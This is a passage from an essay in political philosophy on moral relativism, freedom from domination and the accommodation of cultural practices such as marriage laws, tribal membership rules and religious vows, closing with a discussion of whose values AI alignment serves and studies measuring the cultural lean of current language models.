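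Those who accept the principle should also apply it inside the other society. A husband who forbids his wife to travel is interfering with her, so he would have to justify this to her. If she has no reason to accept his authority, the principle counts against him before it counts against any foreigner. If she accepts his authority for good reasons, the principle may allow the veto. Even then, it protects her outlook as well as his, which is fairer than deferring to whatever he says their culture requires.

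### Which group sets the standard?

Relativists also have to say which group a judgement is relative to. Suppose a 19-year-old woman's brothers have found her a husband she does not want. In her village, brothers may decide whom their sister marries. Her religious sect says only the bride may decide. The state requires both her consent and her father's. She belongs to all three groups, so if right and wrong depend on her group, it is unclear whether her brothers may marry her off.

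Choosing which group's values apply to her is already a moral decision, so we cannot settle it just by identifying the cultures involved. Her brothers will appeal to the values of the village, and she will appeal to those of the sect. Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, says that cultures constantly meet and change one another's practices, and that no practice can be certified as belonging to a separate culture and therefore immune from outside judgement. People within the village may also disagree more than they appear to.

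The relativist's best answer is that we don't have to choose one group. Harman compares moral judgements with judgements of height. A man may be tall for a man and short for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall without a comparison. In the same way, the marriage is right relative to the village's standards and wrong by those of the sect and the state. This is coherent, but the brothers can no longer defend the marriage by saying that it is right *here*, because it is also wrong here by two other standards. The woman still has to decide what to do, and relativism gives her no reason to follow the village instead of the sect.

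A relativist could instead make moral truth relative to each individual. That avoids conflicts between groups, but it gives up what many relativists value most, which is that morality is shared and not just personal opinion. It also wouldn't help the brothers, because the marriage would be right by their standards but wrong by hers.

The comparison to height has a further problem. If "the marriage is wrong" only means "wrong by my standards", the woman and her brothers do not seem to disagree, just as two people in different towns do not disagree when one says it is raining and the other says it isn't. But tolerance means putting up with something one rejects, so a view that removes the disagreement leaves nothing to tolerate. A relativist can reply that the woman and her brothers still disagree in practice, because she will either marry the man or not. That is true, but since only one of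 these can happen, saying "right for them, wrong for her" does not help anyone decide which should.

### Are reformers wrong by definition?

If whatever a society accepts is right for it, then someone who condemns an accepted practice must be mistaken. Ambedkar would have been wrong about caste in 1936 because most Hindus accepted it. If he had persuaded them all, he would have become right with the same arguments. This seems to be the wrong account of what reformers do. They claim that people should abandon a practice because it is already wrong.

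Relativists can answer that a society's real standards may differ from what its members think they are. People can misunderstand what their own principles imply, just as they can make mistakes in arithmetic. American abolitionists could say that slavery violated the equality the country had proclaimed in 1776. On this view, they were right by American standards even while most Americans disagreed. Herskovits's appeal to underlying cultural values and Walzer's account of moral progress work the same way.

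This answer works for many reformers. Na'ini argued against absolute monarchy from beliefs about God that his opponents shared, and Confucians who want checks on rulers can quote Mencius. It works less well for reformers who, like Ambedkar, reject their society's fundamental standards. A relativist could look for a deeper Hindu principle that supports him, but if she always finds one that supports the reformer, she is probably choosing principles she already likes.

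A relativist could say that a society's real standards are the ones its members would accept if they were reasonable and well informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why only members should count. If the test is being reasonable and well informed, a foreigner may meet it better than a village chief.

The relativist could also say that standards bind people who have agreed to them, but people usually make such agreements when some have much more power than others. A poor tenant may be prudent to accept a landlord's terms, but a dissident can deny that this gives the landlord any moral authority. Williams's principle that power cannot be justified by acceptance it has itself produced supports the dissident.

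A relativist may accept that some reformers are wrong by their society's standards and right by their own. The reformers can still try to change their society's standards. This position is consistent, though it is hard to believe about slavery. It also gives nobody a reason to silence the reformers or to stop outsiders from helping them.

### Harman on agreements

Relativism itself survives these objections. Gilbert Harman defends a version about why morality binds people at all. In Harman (1975), *Moral relativism defended*, he argues that morality arises when people implicitly agree on how to treat one another. He applies this to what he calls inner judgements, such as "he ought not to have done that". These imply that the person has a reason that could move him to act, and Harman thinks people usually have such reasons only if they share in the agreement.

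Harman uses Hitler to show what this excludes. He finds it odd to say that Hitler *ought not* to have ordered the murder of the Jews, because this treats Hitler as someone our moral reasons could motivate. We can still say that Hitler was evil. By the same reasoning, we might be unable to say that a contented slave owner ought to free his slaves, if nothing he cares about gives him a reason to. But we could still call slavery a terrible evil, help the slaves escape and fight the owner if necessary. He could not object that he never agreed to our morality, because that would mean we have no agreement with him to leave him alone either.

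So Harman's view allows criticism of domination but limits what we can say to the people who dominate others. The limit matters less for a kindly husband. He already cares about his wife and shares many expectations with her, so he may well have a reason to give up his veto. According to the encyclopedia entry *Harman, Gilbert (1938–)*, a moral demand also applies to someone who rejects it only out of ignorance. It would therefore apply to a husband who keeps his veto only because he doesn't realise that his wife fears it.

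However, Harman's view does little to help a republican say what the agreement should contain. He uses bargaining to explain why most people think it worse to harm someone than to refuse help. Rich and strong people benefit from a ban on harming others but would lose by accepting a strong duty to help, so they and the poor and weak settle on a weaker one. The powerful might similarly agree not to beat their dependants while keeping the power to command them. Anyone who thinks this arrangement is unfair needs a standard for judging agreements that doesn't come from the agreement itself.

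### Williams on distance

Williams rejected vulgar relativism but kept what he called a relativism of distance. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he distinguishes real confrontations between outlooks from notional ones. A confrontation is real if people could adopt either outlook in their circumstances without deceiving themselves, and notional if one outlook is no longer possible for them. Nobody today can live as a medieval samurai, even in a community of enthusiasts. Williams thinks words such as "right" and "wrong" apply to a whole outlook only in a real confrontation, so we need not judge the samurai's way of life.

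This does not protect any existing practice. Williams says that all confrontations between cultures today are real, because no society is far enough away. In a later essay, "Human Rights and Relativism", he says it is always either too early or too late for standard relativism. Before two societies meet, neither thinks of itself as "we" and the other as "they". Once they meet, they must work out how to live with each other, and people in the other society may already be some of "us". For example, an Iranian wife who reads foreign newspapers and has a sister in Berlin does not live in a separate moral world.

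Williams treats past societies differently from present ones. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel thinks that if he rejects caste, he must also ask whether he would have been wrong to accept it in a traditional caste society. Williams agrees that we have to ask this about a caste society that exists now, but he sees little point in imagining "Kant at the court of King Arthur", disapproving of the injustice. He also thinks people are wrong to lose confidence in liberal values because nearly everyone in history lacked them. They assume that a value must apply to everyone who ever lived or to nobody.

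It is not obvious where to draw the line between real and notional confrontations. Fricker (2010) argues in *The relativism of blame and Williams's relativism of distance* that Williams's view is unconvincing and perhaps incoherent. Gray (2024) defends it in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, and says that it permits moral judgement of contemporary societies and the recent past. Williams himself doubted that distance prevents us from judging whether past societies were just, because they had conceptions of justice too and ours descend from them. The dispute makes no difference to someone judging present-day marriage laws.

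Williams distinguishes between kinds of criticism. In his view, the most basic violations of human rights, such as torture and arbitrary arrest, are recognisable everywhere as coercion without justification. A patriarchal custom that most women accept may be a less clear case. If the custom's beliefs mainly serve to keep men in power, he thinks it could still count as a violation. If men and women are instead "jointly caught up" in mistaken beliefs, he would criticise the custom but hesitate to call it a violation of human rights. The kindly husband's veto might then be unjust without being a crime like torture, which seems right. But people have to be able to speak freely to find out which description fits a custom, and this is partly why Williams counts free speech as a basic right.

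### Wong on what moralities are for

David Wong concedes the most to relativism while still setting limits. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (Wong 2023), he argues that there is a "bounded plurality" of true moralities rather than a single one. He compares traditions that give most weight to relationships and community with those that give most weight to personal autonomy and rights. Sometimes we disagree with a person from another tradition but still see that she is being reasonable, which makes us less confident that only we are right. Wong calls this moral ambivalence and thinks it is easier to explain if more than one morality can be true.

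Wong thinks people developed moralities to promote cooperation and to help each person bring order to their own motives. A morality that does these jobs badly is inadequate, even if a whole society accepts it. Since people are partly selfish, for example, they will not cooperate for long without some norm of reciprocity, of returning good for good. People also need close relationships, such as those in a family, to become effective agents with a secure sense of who they are.

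These limits count heavily against slavery, since the master takes the slave's labour and owes him nothing in return. But Wong's requirement of reciprocity does not obviously rule out a kindly husband's veto, since he may support and protect his wife in return for obedience, and both may think this a fair exchange. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), Wong adds that people's reasons for accepting a morality must not depend crucially on falsehoods. That would rule out defending the veto by claiming that women cannot make sensible decisions. It would not rule out every defence based on religious duty, unless we could show that the religion was false.

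A republican could argue that freedom from domination belongs on the list of limits because people cooperate badly when some can exploit others at will. This is plausible for strangers and business partners, who will hide what they have from anyone who can seize it. It is harder to show for families, because many unequal families have cooperated for generations. David Copp's theory might support a stronger argument. He thinks every justified moral code must promote certain basic needs, including self-respect. If living at another's mercy damages self-respect everywhere, there is reason for every justified code to oppose it. But this argument faces the same difficulty as Pettit's argument about shame, because a devout wife may find self-respect in obedience.

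Wong does defend something like tolerance. Since serious moral disagreements are inevitable, he thinks any adequate morality will value accommodation, which means staying on peaceful terms with people we disagree with, learning from them and trying to compromise. He bases this on every society's need for cooperation, not on relativism. Accommodation also gives a husband a reason to compromise with a wife who objects to his veto. It would be odd to ask foreigners not to coerce him while allowing him to coerce her.

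### Critics of relativism who defend hierarchy

None of these versions of relativism protects domination from criticism. A relativist can say that a husband's authority is justified by his culture's standards, but that does not oblige anyone else, including his wife, to tolerate it. To argue for tolerance, the relativist needs a further value, such as peace or respect for other people's choices, and opponents of domination can appeal to the same values.

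However, this does not prove that freedom from domination is valid everywhere. Williams's argument in *Morality* is against inferring tolerance from relativism, and it would work just as well if moral truth were relative. The boundary and reformer problems make some versions of relativism less attractive, but Harman, Williams and Wong each have replies to them. Even if all relativists were wrong, we would still have to work out which moral judgements were true. Qutb, who thought God's law bound every society, was no relativist, and a believer in caste need not be one either. Such people would welcome the defeat of relativism as much as Pettit would, and he would still have to give them reasons to reject domination.

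A critic of Iran's travel law can say that the law is unjust now, explain why to Iranians who may agree or disagree, and listen to their replies, without first deciding whether every society in history should have had a different law.

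## Protecting people from domination without suppressing ways of life

Whether a law is unjust and what anyone may do about it are separate questions. In *Republicanism Across Cultures*, Pettit argues that freedom from domination is good in every society, but he concedes that this does not entitle a state to impose it on others. These views are consistent, just as a doctor can be certain that a patient should stop smoking and still have no right to lock up his cigarettes.

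Someone who thinks a practice is dominating can say so, support insiders who want to change it, make sure that anyone can leave, or use coercion to end it. Each response involves more power over others than the one before, so each needs more justification.

| Response | Applied to Iran's travel law | What must be true besides the law being unjust |
|---|---|---|
| Say so | A Swedish minister criticises the law | She has her facts right and will listen to replies |
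| Support internal critics | A foundation pays Iranian lawyers who challenge travel bans | The lawyers want the money, and it does not endanger or discredit them |
| Guarantee exit | European countries give asylum to wives who flee | Wives can get out, and the help does not leave their children or relatives worse off |
| Coerce | Other governments impose sanctions until Iran repeals the law | Sanctions are likely to work, do little harm to bystanders, and come from someone who answers for them |

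Even foreign support for dissidents can backfire. In 2006 the US government asked Congress for $75 million to promote democracy in Iran, and several well-known Iranian dissidents said they did not want the money because the authorities could then treat any critic as an American agent. Asylum is of little use to a wife who cannot leave her country without her husband's signature. Sanctions raise prices for wives as well as husbands, and a foreign government that can punish a country whenever it likes has unchecked power of its own. Rawls thinks liberal governments should tolerate societies that meet his standard of decency, and a republican who rejects that standard can still share his reluctance to coerce.

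Coercion is easier to justify when a state uses it to protect people who live under its own laws. If a family in Stockholm locks up a daughter until she agrees to marry, the police should free her, by force if necessary. Most of the philosophical dispute is about less extreme cases, in which a religious or ethnic group in a liberal country runs its affairs in ways liberals dislike.

### Kukathas and Okin on the right to leave

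The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would let cultural groups do almost anything except stop people from leaving. Many liberals would tolerate a group only if it respects its members' autonomy. Fagan explains in *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights* that Kukathas replies that some communities do not value autonomy, so it cannot be the basis of an authority over all of them. Kukathas relies instead on one right, the freedom to associate with others and to leave them.

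The title of Kukathas's book *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) comes from an image of society as a sea with many islands. According to *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021), this society is liberal because people can move between islands, whatever the rules on each one. Most liberals think the freedom to associate and to leave is necessary for a liberal society, but Kukathas is unusual in thinking it is sufficient.

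Kukathas accepts that some islands would be unpleasant. Parents might leave their children illiterate, arrange their marriages or refuse them ordinary medical care. But he thinks a state strong enough to prevent all this would be more dangerous than the groups it supervised. Republicans should take this argument seriously, since they also fear unchecked power. Kukathas also holds that what a person would lose by leaving may affect her decision but does not affect her freedom to make it.

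The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin disagreed. Their best-known exchange, whose titles Reitman (2005) sets side by side in *Multiculturalism and feminism*, was about whether multiculturalism is bad for women and whether feminism is bad for multiculturalism. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), Okin argues that the people who most need to leave a group are often the least able to. Families may keep girls out of school, marry them off young and teach them from childhood that a good woman stays. The difficulty of leaving also weakens the position of women who never think of leaving, because leaders listen more carefully to members they might lose.

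Okin's pattern is common but not universal. In many ultra-Orthodox Jewish communities, girls learn more secular subjects than boys, and a young man who leaves may have trouble with basic mathematics. So it is better to find out who in a particular group can realistically leave than to assume it.

### What leaving costs

Santa Clara Pueblo's *Title IV* (2025), the membership code of a Native American tribe in New Mexico, sets out unusually clearly what a member loses by leaving. An adult who wants to give up her membership must appear before the tribal council, and a majority must approve. She then has 30 days to move out of her home on tribal land. She can no longer farm, graze animals, hunt, fish or vote there, and she loses the tribe's services. She can never rejoin or apply to live there again. A member who helps her exercise any of her old rights can be fined up to $1,000.

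The tribe has reasons for some of this. Its land is limited, and the form includes a question about which tribe the person is transferring to, which suggests that some people leave one tribe to join another. A member can also move to Albuquerque without resigning. But the rule does not quite meet even Kukathas's standard, because the council may refuse to let someone resign.

Lack of income can be as great an obstacle to leaving a community as lack of land. Hutterites, a Christian group who live on communal farms in North America, own nothing individually. When two expelled members of a colony sued for a share of its assets, the Supreme Court of Canada rejected their claim in 1970. The colony had reason to object, since it might have to sell farmland if everyone who left took a full share. A grant to cover the first few months outside would protect people who leave, at much less risk to those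 who stay.

Some people who leave a group also lose custody of their children. In 2015 a Brooklyn judge gave a father custody of three children after their mother stopped living as a Hasidic Jew, because she had agreed in the divorce to raise them Hasidic. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2017. The mother had always been free to leave in Kukathas's sense, but a secular court deprived her of custody for two years because she did. A state that wants people to be able to leave has to consider its own custody, divorce and property law as well as the group's rules.

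### Julia Martinez and her tribe

Being able to leave a community does not help someone who wants to stay. Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo and lived on its reservation. In 1939 its council decided to admit the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. Martinez married a Navajo man in 1941. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), their children grew up on the reservation but could not vote in tribal elections, hold secular office or inherit their mother's home, and would have no right to remain on the reservation after her death. Skenandore (2002) adds that they could not use tribal services, including health care.

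Martinez tried to persuade the tribe to change the rule. When that failed, she and her daughter Audrey sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which forbids tribes to deny anyone the equal protection of their laws. The trial judge acknowledged that Audrey was culturally Santa Claran but upheld the rule. He thought the people of Santa Clara should choose which traditions to keep, partly because they "must live with the decision every day". An appeals court reversed his decision, noting that the rule was recent and did a poor job of identifying who was culturally Santa Claran.

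The Supreme Court held that the tribe was immune from such suits and that the Act let federal courts intervene only on behalf of people a tribe had detained. It did not rule on whether the membership rule was fair. Congress had wanted to protect tribal self-government as well as individual members, and the justices said tribal institutions could deal with other complaints. But the Santa Clara council held the tribe's judicial power, as the justices mentioned in a footnote, so Martinez could complain about the council only to the council itself.

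Skenandore describes how feminists disagree about the case. Catharine MacKinnon, a legal scholar, sees in it men's power over women presented as tribal tradition. Skenandore, who is Oneida, admits that the rule discriminated but thinks the outcome was right, because a tribe has to define its own membership to preserve its identity. She objects that MacKinnon makes Martinez choose between being a woman and being Santa Claran.

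That is a fair criticism of anyone who ignores the tribe's importance to its women. But Martinez herself had refused that choice. She went to court so that her children could belong to the tribe, and it was the 1939 rule that made her choose between her husband and her children's membership. Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, criticises the philosopher Will Kymlicka for suggesting that groups can protect themselves from outsiders without necessarily threatening their own members' freedom, and in Santa Clara the same rule protected the tribe from outsiders and threatened its members' freedom.

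The rule was also not simply an ancient custom. Skenandore notes that the tribe's 1935 rules let the council adopt the children of mixed marriages, and that the constitution behind those rules came from the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs. The political theorist Sarah Song argues that majority institutions have often reinforced inequality between men and women in minority communities, and she includes aboriginal membership rules among her examples.

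The case is especially hard for a republican because the tribe is itself at the mercy of Congress, which can limit or even abolish tribal self-government whenever it likes. *Non-domination and the Accommodation of Minority Social Practice* observes that preventing domination between groups can conflict with preventing it within them. If federal judges had struck down the rule, they would have freed the Martinez children from the council's decision by increasing federal control over the tribe.

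Members eventually voted overwhelmingly to change the rule, according to *Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012), and the council repealed the 1939 ordinance in December 2014. This supports those who trusted the tribe to reform itself, though the repeal came 36 years after the Supreme Court's decision.

The new rules treat mothers and fathers alike but still give the council unchecked power. Under Santa Clara Pueblo's *Title IV* (2026), someone of Audrey's generation with one parent in the tribe must apply to the council and state, among other things, whether she has ever disobeyed it. The council can reject her without giving a reason, and no court can review its decision. These rules might satisfy someone who objected only to sex discrimination, but a republican would want the applicant to be able to appeal to a body the council does not control. That body need not be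 federal, since the Southwest Intertribal Court of Appeals already exists to hear cases from tribes that choose to use it.

### When accommodation reduces domination

A government can accommodate a group's practice by exempting it from a general law, giving it money or letting the group run its own institutions. In *Cultural accommodation and domination*, Lovett assumes the republican view that freedom from domination is an especially important value, and concludes that accommodation can sometimes serve it even when the practice involves domination.

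South African marriage law shows how a state can protect wives from domination without suppressing customary marriage. Under apartheid, the state did not fully recognise African customary marriages, and the law treated many of the wives as minors under their husbands' guardianship. An Act that took effect in 2000 recognised these marriages, including those with more than one wife, and gave wives the same legal capacity as their husbands. It requires a husband who wants to take another wife to ask a court to approve a contract about the family's property. Some husbands ignore this, so the protection is incomplete. But withholding full recognition had not ended polygamy, and had made it harder for wives to go to court.

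In Israel, rabbinical courts control marriage and divorce for Jewish citizens, and a wife generally cannot get a divorce unless her husband consents. Some husbands demand money or concessions over the children in return. Unlike the South African reform, which gave wives a way to challenge their husbands, this accommodation puts the state's authority behind a husband's refusal. A government deciding whether to accommodate a practice therefore needs to know what people would do if it withheld recognition, and whether recognition would give the weaker party somewhere to appeal.

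### France's ban on religious signs in schools

In March 2004 France banned pupils in state schools from wearing clothes or signs that conspicuously show their religion. The ban covers Muslim headscarves, skullcaps and large crosses, but most of the debate was about headscarves. Supporters had an argument that republicans should respect. An official commission had heard that relatives and classmates were pressuring some girls to cover their hair, and a ban gives these girls a good excuse not to, because nobody can blame them for obeying the law.

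The political theorist Cécile Laborde opposes the ban on headscarves in schools in *Critical Republicanism* (2008), although she agrees that families and neighbours can dominate girls. She wants schools to teach pupils how to question what their families and the wider society tell them. If the state instead makes a girl uncover her hair for her own good, it assumes she cannot judge for herself and may itself dominate her. In *Varied Moral World*, Parekh describes Muslim girls who wore the scarf freely, partly to reassure their conservative parents that school would not corrupt them and partly to show boys how they wished to be treated. Banning the scarf took away their way of reconciling home and school.

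Berlin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes on this point, would say that the state is coercing these girls even if the ban benefits them, as a supporter could argue. A French official may think the ban does more good than harm, but he should count the girls' loss of a choice among the harms.

Parliament passed the law by a huge majority, but Muslim schoolgirls had very little control over the state's power, which makes that power unchecked on Pettit's later account. They were too young to vote and belonged to a minority with hardly any members of parliament. They could also reasonably doubt that the decision passed the tough-luck test, since their own clothing was the main reason for the law. In 2023 the education minister extended the ban to the abaya, a long loose dress. Many shops sell similar dresses, so school staff now have to decide which girls are wearing one for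 religious reasons.

Studies disagree about how restricting headscarves in French schools affected Muslim girls. Abdelgadir and Fouka (2020) found that the 2004 law banning conspicuous religious symbols in public schools reduced the secondary schooling that Muslim girls completed. Maurin and Navarrete (2019) found that girls from Muslim families did better at school after the education ministry told schools to restrict headscarves in 1994. Schools could protect girls who are pressured to cover their hair by punishing harassment and giving them someone to confide in. That would probably miss some pressure at home, but it would let girls who cover their hair willingly continue to do so.

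### Empires that promised to end arbitrary power

In "The Insufficiency of Non-Domination" (2008), Patchen Markell argues that freedom from domination is worth having but is not enough to explain what is wrong with some kinds of rule. He points out that imperial rulers could present themselves as ending arbitrary power. Lord Cromer, for example, who in effect governed Egypt for Britain from 1883 to 1907, took credit, with some justification, for ending whipping, forced labour and corruption. He also condemned the veil and the seclusion of Egyptian women. Yet the historian Leila Ahmed notes that his policies held back girls' education and that in Britain he helped lead the men's campaign against votes for women.

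Markell uses *usurpation* to name a wrong that the concept of domination doesn't cover. People suffer it when they lose their involvement in what happens around them, which can happen even under a power that follows rules. Even if Cromer's officials had all obeyed published regulations and honest courts had corrected their mistakes, Egyptians would still have had little part in deciding how their country changed.

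This is a serious problem for Lovett's account of domination, because such rules would satisfy it. It is less serious for Pettit's, because Egyptians did not control the British, however lawfully the British behaved. But people can control their rulers and still do very little themselves. If federal judges had struck down the Santa Clara rule in 1978, members would not have needed to vote on it in 2012. Markell's argument gives a reason to help internal critics rather than do their work for them, even when both would lead to the same law. How strong this reason is depends on how long people have to wait and what happens to them in the meantime.

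### Devotion and parental authority

Wu (2016), in *Republican Freedom Against Pluralism*, worries conversely that freedom from domination will displace other goods. He imagines an employer who has to sit through tedious meetings before she can dismiss a worker who neglects his job. The procedure protects workers from her whims but makes the economy slightly poorer. He thinks a state devoted to non-domination would likewise have to eliminate religious traditions that produce domination, even if believers value them. Pettit allows people to reject policies that conflict with their considered judgements, but Wu replies that freedom from domination then becomes just one political good among others.

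Sen's example of the disabled woman and her volunteers showed that Wu is right about this, and a republican can admit it. But Wu moves too quickly from judging a tradition dominating to suppressing it. A state can criticise the tradition, or make it easier to leave, without banning it. It can also often remove the dominating power while leaving the devotion intact, as when a church keeps its priests but lets members appeal against their decisions.

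Parental authority is a harder case because young children can neither consent to it nor leave. In a passage that Wu discusses, Pettit allows parents to interfere a great deal as long as they advance their children's interests according to "standard ideas" of those interests. Wu objects that this rules out unusual but legitimate ways of raising children. Amish parents in Wisconsin, for instance, wanted to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. By most Americans' standards, the children needed more schooling, but the US Supreme Court sided with the parents in 1972.

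A narrower limit would protect children without making every family follow the majority. Parents could teach what they believe and expect obedience, but someone outside the family would have to be able to stop serious harm, and children would have to grow up able to leave. Under this limit, the Amish exemption depends on whether someone who left school at 14 can earn a living elsewhere. A young man who has learned carpentry probably can. As Okin's point suggests, his sister may find it harder if she has learned only to keep house.

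### A vow of obedience

Suppose a 25-year-old woman enters a Benedictine convent and later promises to obey its abbess for life. She gives up property, marriage and most of her control over how she spends her day. If valuing freedom from domination meant condemning this way of life, many Christians and Buddhists could not accept that value from within their own traditions.

According to Chambers, in *Sex, Culture, and Justice*, the state may have reason to intervene when social influences lead people to make choices that disadvantage them. A critic could apply this to a nun who grew up among nuns and now has no income. But Chambers's test concerns the choice and its results, while a republican looks at the abbess's power. The vow does not make the abbess dominate her if these conditions hold:

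- She made the vow as an adult who knew what it involved, and nobody would have punished her for refusing.
- The abbess's authority has limits, and someone independent of the abbess can enforce them.
- She can leave without anyone forcing her back and without becoming destitute.

Catholic law protects the freedom to choose religious life fairly well. A newcomer spends at least a year as a novice and then at least three years under temporary vows before she can take vows for life, and a vow made through force, grave fear or deceit is invalid. How free her choice was also depends on her family, and the tests for adaptive preferences apply here too.

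The limits on superiors are less reliable. Church law forbids them to make a nun reveal her private conscience, and outside officials are supposed to visit. Yet in 2019 Pope Francis acknowledged that priests and bishops had sexually abused nuns. If an abbess reads the nuns' letters and controls the telephone, a nun may have no way to reach the people meant to protect her.

Whether a nun can leave her convent depends largely on the state. In medieval England the king could order officials to arrest a runaway nun and return her, and French law enforced monastic vows until 1790. A modern nun can make the same promise and mean it just as much, but the police will not bring her back if she leaves. The Church still regards her vow as binding before God, and she still needs permission to be released from it. She may object that a vow she can walk away from is not really a vow, but she has lost nothing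 she needs in order to keep it.

She may still be unable to afford to leave. Under Church law, a nun who leaves cannot claim anything for her years of work, although her order should treat her with fairness and charity. She could probably find a job at 30, but at 70, with no savings, she would depend on the order's charity. An abbess who knew this could make her do almost anything. If the convent could afford it, a pension in her own name would protect her without changing the vow.

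## Choosing the values an AI system serves

A woman in Tehran, her husband and their cleric can all ask the same AI system whether a wife should travel alone. The company that trained the system has to decide how far the answers should follow the company's values, those of the person asking, or those of the people around that person. Researchers call the work of making AI systems act on human intentions or values *alignment*. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) framed the question of whose values to use in a way that later writers still start from.

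### Fair principles instead of one doctrine

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, argues that a system should not simply do whatever people's behaviour suggests they prefer. People sometimes want things that harm them. They also have preferences about how others should live, and people with few opportunities may learn to want little. If a husband wanted his wife to stay at home and she had given up asking to go abroad, a system that observed the couple for a year would find no conflict in their behaviour.

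Gabriel therefore wants AI systems to follow principles, and he proposes looking for ones that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair. He does not think the task is to discover the true morality and program it in. Even someone who had found it could not convince everyone else by argument, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel warns that this "could ultimately lead to forms of domination".

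One possible source of values for an AI system is Rawls's overlapping consensus, which Gabriel thinks human rights may already have. Another is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, which means asking what rules people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or position in society. Someone who might be either the husband or the wife would probably not choose a rule that lets one cancel the other's journeys. Both ideas assume that people are free and equal, so, like Pettit's argument from equal status, they give a believer in caste no reason to change his mind. Gabriel also considers combining people's opinions, for example by voting, but economists have proved that any method of turning individual rankings into a collective one breaks some condition that seems reasonable.

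Under a simpler plan, each system would follow the principles of justice of the society where people use it. Gabriel finds this appealing up to a point, but objects that some practices are oppressive even where most people support them, and that a technology may need built-in limits against such practices. He was cautious about how much agreement on these limits existed in 2020. A review of 84 sets of AI principles had found common themes such as fairness and privacy, but companies had written the largest share of the documents, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia had contributed few.

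Gabriel does not define domination as Pettit does, and *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines what the worry about domination could mean. A chatbot that will not write in gender-sensitive language does not claim that the user has a duty to avoid such language, so it exercises no authority over her. It might still coerce her by restricting what she can do, but the main coercer would then be whoever set the restriction. Pettit also distinguishes a penalty from a withheld favour, and a chatbot that refuses to help a husband control his wife withholds a favour without taking away any of his liberties.

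In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost, rather than whether it is aligned in general. When the husband gives a system instructions, he is its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. His wife gives no instructions but lives with the results, so the system can be well aligned with him but badly misaligned with her. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a problem of governance, so it matters who controls the choice of values.

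Another criticism is that values are not quantities that engineers can extract from behaviour. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, illustrates this with an old example from philosophy and anthropology. The same movement of an eyelid can be a twitch, a wink or a parody of a wink, and only someone who knows the social setting can tell which. Similarly, a wife who cancels a trip might be ill, generous or frightened. Schmer-Galunder criticises alignment that relies on such surface signals as "thin", a different sense of the word from Walzer's. She wants affected communities to have more authority to interpret their own values. That would correct many mistakes by outsiders, but if husbands do the interpreting, they may report that a frightened wife was being generous.

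### Which values current models lean towards

Early tests compared chatbots' answers with opinion polls. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists several, including GlobalOpinionQA, a 2023 set of questions drawn from two international surveys. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises another early evaluation, which found that five of OpenAI's GPT models, all now obsolete, gave answers closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

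More recently, Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice instead of opinions. The prompts represented users from ten countries and described ten personal dilemmas, including an arranged marriage, a woman's career after marriage and a disagreement with a manager. Some prompts named the user's country, and some were in its language. Two other language models then rated all 840 answers on a scale from 1 (most group-oriented) to 5 (most individualist).

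Jeripity Venkata converted each country's World Values Survey answers to the scale used for the models' answers, then subtracted them from the models' scores. For women's careers in India, for example, a model answer rated 3.9 and a survey score of 2.08 give a gap of 1.82. On average, the models scored 0.76 more individualist than the survey. Nigeria had the largest gap, at 1.85. Japan was the only country for which the models scored less individualist than the survey, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes in the training data. The topics with the largest gaps were women's careers and arranged marriage. On workplace questions, however, the models tended to advise caution even when the user knew of a better solution than the manager's.

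The size of these gaps is questionable. The study compares advice about arranged marriage with attitudes to divorce, but someone can approve of both. The survey questions it lists also do not match their labels. In the survey's questionnaire, question 75, which the study uses for gender roles, is about confidence in universities. Question 45, which it uses for divorce, is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. These mismatches may be errors in the write-up. If the study did use these questions, the gaps mean little, and the Japanese result may come from the choice of questions rather than from stereotypes.

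Comparisons between prompts are more trustworthy because they do not depend on the survey. When the prompt named the user's country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice slightly more group-oriented and Gemini's slightly more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference. A woman might get different advice about her marriage depending on the language she asks in, which the companies are unlikely to have intended. All three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

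In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) looked at how stable such scores are. They gave 20 models scenarios with two legitimate courses of action, varying the topic and the role the model played. They also gave 11 of the models a Russian translation. The models kept roughly the same order, so a model that was more traditional than another in one version was usually more traditional in the rest. But the scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. For comparison, Jeripity Venkata's average gap is 19% of a 1-to-5 scale. The two studies measure different things, so neither result invalidates the other, but different wording could plausibly make the same models look much more or much less individualist.

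Questionnaire answers may also be poor predictors of a model's conduct. Didenko and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark in which models' answers had almost no correlation (about 0.04) with how they completed descriptions of concrete situations. Someone who wants to know whether a model would help a husband control his wife should therefore test it with a request such a husband might make, rather than ask for its views on marriage.

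The evidence for an individualist lean is reasonable, though nobody knows how large it is in the newest models. But an individualist lean is different from concern about domination. If a student in India asks about a match her parents have arranged, an assistant that tells her to follow her heart is promoting a thick ideal of autonomy. An assistant that instead asks whether she can refuse safely, and tells her whom to call if she can't, would protect her from domination while leaving her free to accept the match out of respect for her parents. Only the first answer tells her how to live, but a rating scale from group to individual would probably score both as individualist.

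### Would each proposal protect the wife?

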